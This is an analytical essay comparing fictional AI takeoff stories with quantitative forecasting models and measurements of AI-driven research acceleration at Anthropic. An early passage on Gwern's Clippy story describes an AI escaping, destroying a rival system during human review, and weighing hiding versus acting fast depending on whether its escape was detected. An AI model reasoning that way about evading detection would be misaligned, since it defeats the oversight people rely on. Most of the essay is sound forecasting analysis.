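Stories are more useful as a source of hypotheses. Nobody can give a probability to a possibility that hasn't occurred to them, and Yudkowsky himself argues that most of the work is in finding the right possibility to consider. Novelists' ideas do need to be checked against something else because, as he could point out, novelists search for exciting possibilities and so will often find the wrong ones. That doesn't make their ideas worthless. Yudkowsky evidently sees some use in stories, since he wrote the one about the alien message and helped write the one about Sable.

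Vinge also thought carefully about the future of AI outside his novels. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he suggests that science-fiction writers may have been the first to feel the concrete impact of the idea of a singularity, since they have to imagine particular futures. *LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge* (2026) argues that his novels, written long before language models existed, describe working with them uncannily well. This is some evidence of foresight, but readers in 2026 already know what to look for, so they will notice the passages that came true more readily than those that didn't.

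Gwern's story contains at least two mechanisms that the growth equation omits. One is a race between loops that run at different speeds. A national laboratory has an AI far larger than Clippy. To keep this AI safe, the laboratory has people and weaker models check all its work. The AI recognises the danger and tells its managers to shut everything down. They run it again to make sure, and Clippy destroys it while they are checking. An equation with one A can't represent this race, because the outcome depends on how the two systems' review times compare.

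The other mechanism is haste caused by a lack of information. After escaping, Clippy considers hiding for years, which would give it a better chance if nobody had noticed the escape. It cannot find out whether anyone has, so it acts at once. The lack of information speeds up the takeoff here, whereas in most models it slows the takeoff.

Suppose an AI that hides succeeds 90% of the time if nobody has noticed it and never if somebody has, while an AI that acts quickly succeeds 60% of the time either way. Acting quickly is then better only if the chance of having been noticed is above one in three. Clippy is sure that nobody has noticed it but hurries anyway, which is a bad choice on these numbers, and Gwern calls the decision Clippy's biggest mistake. With other numbers, hurrying would be right. Developers could change the numbers, for instance by making an escape easier or harder to detect,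 but an estimate of p would not show this.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, tries to combine the two approaches by backing a month-by-month story with forecasting models.

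## What forecasting models assume

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over its research. The story's pace is based on a takeoff forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues, who divided the rise in AI capability into three steps. For each step, they estimated how long human researchers would take alone and how many times faster research would go with AI's help.

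The takeoff begins with a "superhuman coder", an AI that programs as well as the company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. In three further steps, AI matches the best human researchers at every part of AI research, then becomes far better at AI research than any of them, and finally becomes far better than people at every kind of mental work.

| Step | Time for human researchers alone | Speed-up from AI, start to end | Time with AI's help |
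|---|---|---|---|
| To the level of the best AI researchers | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 4.8 months |
| To far above them at AI research | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 3.6 months |
| To far above people at everything | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 1.9 months |

The last column assumes that the speed-up rises smoothly within each step. A step that would take human researchers H years then takes H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a) years, where a and b are the speed-ups at its start and end. So 118 years of human research take about ten months, roughly March to December 2027 in the story.

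The forecast has no separate input for data, and experiments affect it only through the speed-ups. OpenBrain's AI writes code far more than five times as fast as people, but the company still has to wait for its chips to run experiments, so the overall speed-up starts at 5. The later speed-ups require AI to get much more out of each experiment. If a shortage of experiments kept the speed-up from passing 25, the second and third steps would take more than four and a half years instead of five and a half months.

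Another weak point is retraining. OpenBrain trains its AI almost continuously from early 2027, so the story has few long waits for a new model. Chan and colleagues note that real training runs can take three months or more. The last two steps would leave time for only one such run, so most of the gain would have to come from smaller changes to existing models.

The length of the takeoff is most sensitive to the speed-ups, and halving all of them would double it from ten months to twenty. They are also the least certain inputs, because they are judgements about AI systems that nobody had built. Kokotajlo and colleagues published their numbers, so a reader who doubts one can change it and see how much longer the takeoff becomes.

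### How the scenario has fared

In February 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Most of the qualitative predictions were on track, but quantities such as benchmark scores had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the superhuman coder would arrive in the spring of 2028, about three years after the scenario's publication instead of two.

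These grades are much weaker evidence about takeoff itself. Even in the story, AI sped up research only slightly in 2025, so that year's events couldn't test 25-fold or 250-fold speed-ups. AI could reach the starting point a year late and still go through all three steps in ten months.

By then the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, had released the AI Futures Model (December 2025), which calculates the speed-ups instead of taking each one from a forecaster. In this model, coding labour and experimental compute together determine how many experiments a company can run. "Research taste", or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how useful each one is. The resulting research effort improves the software, with diminishing returns. Better software and larger training runs then produce AI with more coding ability and better research taste, which feed into the next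 round of research.

On a fixed number of chips, better coding ability alone soon stops helping, but better research taste can sustain the cycle of self-improvement. If a tenfold improvement in software triples the value of each experiment, and the next tenfold improvement needs twice as much research effort as the last, the next one takes two thirds as long. If it needs four times as much effort, it takes a third longer. The length of the takeoff therefore depends heavily on how quickly taste improves, which is very hard to measure. Nobody has yet observed an AI with much better research taste than the best people.

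The group's new model first put fully automated coding about three years later than its previous model had, mainly because it gave AI a smaller effect on research before that point. During 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again, after AI managed long programming tasks sooner than expected. Both changes concern when takeoff starts and don't by themselves indicate how long it lasts. Like its predecessor, the new model counts experiments but doesn't include a separate, limited supply of data.

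### Davidson's model of the whole economy

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) covers chips, investment and the wider economy as well as software. He measures takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of all work, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do 100%.

In Davidson's model, AI's ability depends on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson had to guess how much more effective compute AI would need to do 100% of work than to do 20%. The difference in brain size between less and more able people suggests a factor of less than ten. But GPT-4 used about 100 times as much effective compute as GPT-3, and the step from 20% to 100% of work looked larger than the step between those two models. He settled on a range from ten to a billion times, with the most weight around 10,000. The length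 of takeoff is most sensitive to this gap.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates that effective compute now grows about tenfold a year. Each year, chips improve by a factor of 1.5, spending on them grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which multiplies to about 11. At tenfold a year, a 10,000-fold gap would take four years to cross and a billion-fold gap would take nine.

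Two feedback loops speed up AI progress in Davidson's model. Impressive AI attracts investors, who pay for more chips, and AI does a growing share of the research on both chips and software. Davidson illustrates the second loop with a rough calculation. If 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose it takes 100 times as many, or 4 million, by the time AI can do all the work. Training such an AI takes so much computing power that a tenth of the chips used could then run 100 million copies of it. The copies would do 4 million researcher-years of work in about two weeks if they could divide it perfectly. Davidson gives a rounded figure of a month.

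The full model predicts less acceleration, because the copies duplicate work and have to wait for whatever they can't do themselves. Davidson set the elasticity of substitution at about 0.67. With the equal weights used earlier for labour and experimental compute, unlimited labour would raise research effort only fourfold if compute stayed fixed. In Davidson's model the other inputs grow too, so this ceiling rises. Setting either this elasticity or the benefit of parallel work very low can remove the acceleration entirely.

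Davidson ran thousands of simulations, varying the model's inputs, 16 of which are the main ones. His central estimate is that it takes about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of work to AI that can do 100%, and then 1 to 12 months to go from full human ability to superintelligence. So whether the takeoff counts as slow or fast depends on when one starts measuring.

The model barely represents access to information. It has no separate supply of data, so effective compute turns into ability as if enough suitable data were always available. If some jobs required data that companies refused to share, the gap between 20% and 100% would be wider, but readers would have to make that adjustment themselves. The model also has no fixed delay for each round of retraining. In contrast, its version of self-modification is unusually broad, since AI can speed up progress in chips as well as software.

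### How long a software explosion would take

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, narrows the question to software. Eth and Davidson assumed that AI can already do all AI research and that the stock of chips is fixed, then asked whether r, the return to research, is above 1. According to a comparison by Tadepalli, they estimated r at between 1 and 4, based on how quickly technologies improved relative to the growth in research inputs.

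A value of r above 1 means that progress accelerates, but it doesn't determine for how long. Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated this in a later model by also specifying how much AI speeds up research at the start and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They estimated about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

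The basic equation has no separate term for data either. Its effect is included in r, because developers trained on more and more data during the years used to estimate r. Some of the gains credited to research effort may therefore have come from the additional data. Eth and Davidson do discuss experiments, and expect them to need fewer resources as algorithms improve. The equation also omits retraining, but Davidson analysed it separately and concluded that retraining would slow acceleration without preventing it.

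Chan and colleagues used the same equation to calculate a date. Their September 2026 paper has more than 20 authors, including Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*.

Averaging three estimates gives λ = 1.40 for the effect of research labour and β = 1.01 for the rising difficulty of ideas. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, research is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

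A λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of progress by 2.6, yet Chan and colleagues say that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. We can keep their r of about 1.39 and lower λ to see how much its value matters.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until research is ten times as fast |
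|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.39 | 89% | 37 months |

The same r can give a wait of a year and a half or of more than three years. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, as in earlier examples, the wait is about five years.

The 17-month figure also holds only if r stays constant and neither data nor experiments become a bottleneck, since the equation leaves both out. On the limited evidence available, Chan and colleagues think a software explosion isn't possible if the compute needed for experiments grows in step with the largest training runs, but they don't know whether it does. They are more hopeful about data for AI research. Long training runs could slow progress unless developers can keep improving one model or train new ones more efficiently.

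Their remaining condition concerns tasks that AI can't do. They cite a theoretical paper in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can produce an explosion even though some tasks stay difficult, but they know of no data showing which tasks those would be.

### More kinds of work, or cheaper work

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* deals with this last problem. Most earlier models use a single number for the quality of AI software and start from complete automation. Tadepalli uses two numbers, capability and efficiency, and allows partial automation. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

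Tadepalli treats research tasks as complements. Let L be human labour, X the AI labour that the chips can supply, α the share of tasks AI can do, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Research output then can't exceed either L + X, the total labour available, or L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), the most output possible when people must do the remaining tasks.

The table uses Tadepalli's σ of 0.61. Its entries are multiples of what the human researchers would produce without AI.

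| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to the human staff | 10 times the human staff | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 207 | 367 |
| 99% | 2 | 11 | 959 | 134,000 |

If a company's AI can do half the tasks, the company gains almost nothing by increasing the AI's labour from a thousand times that of its staff to an unlimited amount, because research can't go faster than people do the other half. Economists call this the Baumol effect. If the AI can do 99% of the tasks but supplies only as much labour as the staff, the company has twice as much labour as before, so it can do at most twice as much research, even if the AI learns the remaining tasks.

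For acceleration to sustain itself on fixed chips, AI labour and the ceiling set by the human tasks must therefore both more than double each time total research effort to date doubles. Each has its own version of r, and the slower-growing one limits the pace of acceleration.

Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency by dividing the logarithm of yearly growth in AI's efficiency (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold). The result is 1.07, just above the threshold. For capability, nobody has a full list of research tasks, so he uses time horizons from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes half the time. Given how the lengths of METR's tasks are distributed, each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the work still left to people. After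 removing the part of the trend that came from larger training runs, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45, well above the threshold.

This measure probably overstates AI's abilities, because people also find some short tasks hard to hand over. Choosing a research direction might take an experienced scientist ten minutes, so the model treats it as a short task that AI automated years ago.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1. In 37%, only the return on capability was above 1, and in 7%, only the return on efficiency was. He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect what researchers have published, and the data is noisy and mostly historical. He is more confident that efficiency is usually the weaker of the two, as it was in 80% of the simulations.

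The result is most sensitive to how fast efficiency is improving. No simulation in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The four estimates he combines range from 9% a year to more than threefold a year. Used alone, the lowest would give returns of about 0.1 and the highest about 1.4. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%.

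The model leaves out experiments, data supply and retraining delays. Tadepalli calls it a theory of what AI labour can contribute, to which other limits have yet to be added. It also counts any improvement on a task that AI can already do as greater efficiency, so an AI with far better research taste than any person would appear only as cheaper labour. In the AI Futures Model, such taste drives much of the acceleration. His 49% figure could therefore be too high because the model omits experiments, or too low because it omits superhuman research taste.

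### Loops of design, data and cooperation

Genewein and colleagues treat information more directly than the numerical models do, though they don't forecast how long takeoff would last. One of the colleagues, Hutter, doubted in 2012 that intelligence could explode on fixed computing power. They describe three loops through which AI could improve itself, each with a parallel in human history.

The first kind of improvement resembles genetic evolution and changes the system's design, including its code and chips. The second resembles culture. An AI produces proofs, tools or worked solutions that save effort later, and its successor can learn from them. AlphaZero improved this way while its design stayed fixed. The third is cooperation, in which specialists free up resources that allow further specialisation. For example, Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had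 to grow his own food.

The first loop is self-modification in the usual sense, and the second creates some of the information that a system lacks. Human genes change slowly, so most recent human progress has come through the other two loops. AI can also change its design quickly, which is a reason to expect a faster rise than anything in human history.

But the loops need a way to tell good changes from bad ones. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers. If AI produces new designs and data faster than anyone can judge them, the systems could stop improving or even get worse. AlphaZero could rely on the rules of the game, but a laboratory trying to improve research judgement has no equivalent rules.

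On this account, a fast takeoff requires feedback that keeps up with the AI in quantity and quality, and resource needs that don't grow too quickly with each round of improvement. Even very fast AI researchers would have to wait for increasingly large experiments and better chips. The most dramatic growth would require AI that improves itself across many abilities without human help.

Even if effective compute grows steadily, how fast ability grows depends on how the two are related. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, ability grows linearly if each equal gain takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, and exponentially if ability rises in proportion to effective compute. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, or something in between. They can't rule out continued acceleration, and suggest that society might face a series of large changes instead of a single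 jump when AI reaches human level.

This account is hard to test because it has no numbers. Still, omitting the evaluation problem is a real gap in the growth equations, which have no term for an AI that mistakes a harmful change for a good one. Such mistakes make research effort less effective, and they could become more common as the work gets harder to check.

### Comparing the models with the stories

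Forecasting models spell out much of what stories of sudden takeoff leave out. They include variables for how much research is being done, how much harder each new idea is to find and, in some models, how many experiments the available chips can run. In Gwern's story, Clippy can finish decades of training in a few days because the plot depends on it. A modeller who wanted the same result would have to choose a value for λ, β or the starting speed-up, which other people could then dispute.

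Stories are often more specific than forecasting models about the information an AI needs. Prime Intellect needs one folder of measurements, and Wintermute needs a single word. A growth equation represents what a system knows only through an efficiency number, A, so the system never lacks a particular fact. The equation either treats training data as unlimited or includes it in A. A model can therefore produce a fast takeoff without specifying where the AI gets its knowledge of biology or whether TSMC's engineers agreed to wear cameras.

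Durations in the stories and the models aren't directly comparable either, because most of the stories run until a machine has taken power or escaped, whereas the models stop when AI reaches a certain level of ability or research reaches a certain speed. The 17 months in the joint paper end when research is going ten times as fast, which may be a long way from superintelligence. *AI 2027* combines a story with a forecast. The forecast covers the ten months of rising ability, but what governments and companies do in that time had to be invented.

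The table below has the same columns as the one for the stories, plus one for the input that matters most.

| Model | What the system can learn from | What it can change about itself | How long the rise takes | What slows or stops it | Most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | No separate limit on data; research needs computing power as well as labour | Software and chips, with no fixed wait for retraining | About 3 years from 20% to 100% of work, then 1 to 12 months | Tasks AI can't do, and duplicated research | The gap in effective compute between 20% and 100% |
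| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Data hidden in r; experiments get cheaper as algorithms improve | Software only, with retraining treated separately | No single figure | Ideas that get harder to find | The return to research, r |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Data and experiments both hidden in the speed-ups | Software, through almost continuous training | About 10 months | Nothing in one ending, people in the other | The speed-ups |
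| AI Futures Model (2025, updated 2026) | An explicit number of experiments, but no separate supply of data | Software, through better coding and research taste | Varies widely with the inputs | Too few experiments, and ideas that get harder to find | How quickly research taste improves |
| Chan and colleagues (2026) | Data and experiments discussed, but left out of the equation | Software, with no wait for retraining in the equation | About 17 months until research is ten times as fast | Any of four bottlenecks | The gap between λ and β |
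| Tadepalli (2026) | Neither data nor experiments | The share of tasks AI can do and the cost of doing them | No duration; growth accelerates in 49% of simulations | The slower of capability and efficiency | The rate of efficiency progress |

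## How strong the improvement loop is at present

Forecasting models depend on an assumption about how much AI speeds up research. By late 2026, AI companies used AI in their own work heavily enough for people to try to measure the effect. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether one improvement in AI yields enough extra research to make the next one come faster. They concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

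### Multiplying three terms

Their condition, in the form used earlier, adds the direct effect of software efficiency on research to its indirect effect through AI capability. To compare it with data, they rearranged it into a product:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Suppose software efficiency rises by 1%. Models become more capable (the third term), more capable models add to research effort (the second), and the extra effort raises efficiency again (the first). If this further rise is more than 1%, progress speeds up even with the same people and chips. In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the second and third terms are both 1, so the product equals the return to research, 1.2.

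Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Like chess Elo, the index is logarithmic, so equal differences in score represent equal ratios of capability.

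This estimate uses a return to research of 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It uses 6.5 for the third term, based on the slope of ECI scores against the logarithm of training compute. At that slope, each additional ECI point requires roughly 15% more efficiency. With a return of 1, research effort must also rise by about 15% per point to sustain the loop, since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1. Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

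The actual gain seems to have been smaller. In early 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. A little over a year later, staff whom Anthropic surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (the document describing the model's abilities and risks) reported a fourfold gain. Over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, which gives a product of 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold rise in productivity over those 16 points.

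### The weakest inputs

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no evidence for the middle term, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. That figure describes how much faster people work, but research also needs chips for experiments. It also comes from Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from Opus 4.8.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the first eight points raised productivity by 30% and the last eight tripled it, the average would still be about 9% per point, but the last eight would have added about 15% each, which is close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

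The return to research is also uncertain. The next table changes only the estimate of software progress, so research inputs still triple every year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining at small scale) | 0.4 | 42% | 0.2 |
| 2.5 times (pretraining at the largest scale) | 0.8 | 18% | 0.5 |
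| 3 times (the value they use) | 1.0 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's estimate for all software) | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

A reasonable central guess is that the loop does not yet sustain itself, but this is not a firm result, because it already would under the highest published estimate. The third term is the best measured of the three, but it relies on the assumption that better algorithms and more training compute raise capability in the same way. Gundlach's experiments with transformers and LSTMs give reason to doubt this.

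The calculation also leaves out economic loops, in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for the chips and data that make AI more capable. In the fuller version of the model, these loops add to the product, and they would need to add another 0.4 for acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues expect them to work more slowly than the software loop.

### Why Naam finds a wider gap

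Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, wrote on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A product of 0.6 would need to be only about 1.7 times larger to reach 1.

A different estimate of the middle term in the same equation can produce a gap like Naam's. Cunningham and colleagues describe a method that doesn't rely on staff surveys and instead multiplies AI's share of research spending by the value of one more ECI point to each AI worker. Older estimates suggest that one point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30% more copies of the AI. If a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI researchers, each point then adds only 1.5 to 3% to research effort. The equation's product is then 0.1 to 0.2, so the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to reach 1.

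The tenth is only an illustration, because no laboratory has published the share of its research spending that goes to running AI. But it shows how much the answer depends on whether one trusts employees' reports or budgets. Budgets may understate what AI contributes if companies are still adjusting to it, and OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute that runs its coding systems suggests that they are. Even if the spending share were half, this method would give a product between 0.5 and 1.

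Naam also doubts that AI can do research alone for long. In OpenAI's internal data, its models working without human help completed only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If failures were independent and nobody corrected them, a chain of 32 such tasks, about a day's work, would succeed less than 1% of the time.

OpenAI's models completed tasks of about 15 minutes 80% of the time. Naam compares this with the coding tasks of about four hours that GPT-5.6 Sol should manage, by his extrapolation from ECI scores. He acknowledges that the tasks are different, so the 16-fold gap isn't like-for-like. The gap is a good reason not to treat benchmark scores as a measure of research ability, but it is weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because a company can correct its AI's mistakes and still get more research done than it would without the AI.

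### What companies report about their own work

Anthropic publishes the most figures about AI's part in its research. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

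The figure may still be informative. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, argued that it implies AI agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. For example, if code has a weight of one third in research output, eight times as much code doubles the output, all else equal. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. The gain is smaller if AI writes longer programs for the same job, or programs that nobody would have bothered to write before.

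Anthropic has also published a graph of Claude's part in its research. By Naam's account, it shows that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none of them autonomously.

Staff surveys suggest much larger gains in productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

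METR had raised similar problems in a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. It criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In its own survey of technical workers, METR asked about speed and value separately. Finishing a task in a tenth of the time gains a company little if the task was barely worth doing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

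If good judgement is the main limit on research, faster programming will help less and less. Some evidence suggests that AI's judgement is improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's own comparison of its models with people, in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

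The most thorough outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. METR's staff spent eleven weeks working with Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff numbers, and the company's own analyses. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

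METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

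Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis. It fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

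METR was confident that training compute hadn't started growing faster. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Researchers told METR that AI helped mostly as an assistant, with some signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

The public has a credible estimate from people who saw the data, but has to take their judgement largely on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

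### Whether METR and Anthropic disagree

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz. METR's headline figure of about 2 measures something different, so it need not contradict Anthropic's estimates.

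METR's figure covers acceleration from all causes. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the additional speed, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast, which is still below 2. METR also had data up to October, including scores for models that Anthropic trained after writing its report. An earlier estimate in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, made without data from the newest models, was 1.7 times.

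METR disputes how Anthropic presented its evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below 2 for the overall acceleration factor and called a factor above 2 plausible. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

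The difference matters because companies use such figures to decide when to take extra precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What a twofold speed-up implies about the loop

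Whether the improvement loop can sustain acceleration depends on how much each gain in capability speeds up research and how much harder the next gain is to achieve. A doubling of research speed therefore doesn't show by itself that the loop can sustain acceleration.

METR's figure allows a rough check. Model scores rise partly because training runs get bigger and partly because software gets better. If training compute grows 4.5 times a year and software efficiency triples, as in data cited by Cunningham and colleagues, software provides about 42% of the progress. For total progress to become 1.9 times as fast while compute growth stays the same, software progress has to become about three times as fast.

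A threefold speed-up over the same 16 ECI points is about 7% per point if progress rises in proportion to research effort. If researchers partly duplicate one another's work (λ = 0.6), effort must have risen nearly sevenfold, or about 13% per point. Both values are below the required 15%, even though they assume AI caused the whole speed-up. The gain per point could be lower still, since Anthropic's newest models have probably gained more than 16 points. But 13% is close enough to 15% that modest errors in the other inputs could reverse the conclusion.

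The threefold figure also raises some doubt about the index, because it would mean that Anthropic's software efficiency had gone from tripling each year to growing about thirtyfold a year. Such a jump is possible, but METR warns that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement.

### Easily checked tasks and broader ability

Naam expects AI to become superhuman in fields where a computer can check the answers, and thinks it already is in some games. But training that raises scores in these fields may do little for open-ended work, such as choosing a research direction.

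Narrow abilities are enough to keep the loop going. Cunningham and colleagues show that broad ability can accelerate less than software progress, or not at all, because each gain in software efficiency may add less to it than the last. Suppose three successive doublings of efficiency take 12, 10 and 8 months, and raise broad ability by 4, 3 and 2 points. Software progress speeds up, but the growth of broad ability slows from 0.33 points a month to 0.30 and then 0.25.

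Narrow progress could still turn into broad progress. An AI that only optimises benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, or one that keeps learning while people use it. Either could remove the data shortage that held back the other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, but they don't rule out this spillover.

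The software loop may be uneven. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient, and even an unlimited improvement can't more than double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress on existing chips accelerates for a while, then slows until AI learns to improve the other process.

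Some parts also have their own limits. If a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, rewriting it can at most double that use. AI agents are good at finding such savings because they can measure the result immediately. A company's first year of automated research could therefore look better than the years that follow.

### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the speed of research from the strength of the loop. He defines a number that works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

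R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives the process of building the next system, and σ is how much harder further progress becomes (not the elasticity of substitution). A small gain leads to larger ones in later rounds if R is above 1, but its effect dies out if R is below 1.

Suppose one more unit of capability could raise research productivity by 10% but makes further progress 8% harder. If 60% of the productivity gain is realized, R is 0.75. The rest is lost to failed tests, waiting for experiments, or good ideas that nobody builds into the next model. AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls a loop with such losses "lossy self-improvement". If a company reduced these losses so that 90% of the gain was realized, R would rise to 1.13 without any change in the model's intelligence.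 Burtsev points out that people can stay involved throughout, as long as they evaluate and use the AI's work efficiently, so a lack of full autonomy doesn't prove that R is below 1.

Hiring more people or buying more chips makes research faster but doesn't change R in Burtsev's basic model, so a company could double its pace with an R of 0.5. Conversely, a loop can already be self-amplifying and show very little acceleration. Suppose each year's progress makes the next gains three times as hard, and an improvement takes six months to feed back into research. If R is 2, a small lead takes about 15 months to double. If R is 1.1, it takes about ten years, and nobody could distinguish the amplification from the usual noise in benchmark scores.

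A graph of rising scores isn't enough to show whether R is above 1. Researchers would have to measure, over several generations of models, how much each generation helps with research and how much harder the remaining problems have become. METR's assessment covers a single year in which AI and other causes changed together, so their effects are hard to separate.

Even a good measurement of R would describe only the present. In one version of Burtsev's model, progress gets harder as research approaches the limit of what current methods can achieve. With today's capability set at 0 and that limit at 1, difficulty at capability x is σ = 2/(1 − x). If the benefit that gets through, χ × a, stays at 5, R falls from 2.5 today to 1.25 halfway to the limit. It reaches 1 at 60% of the way, where the loop stops amplifying, and 0.5 at 80%. A new scientific idea could move the limit further away, but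 today's value of R can't be used to predict whether anyone will find one.

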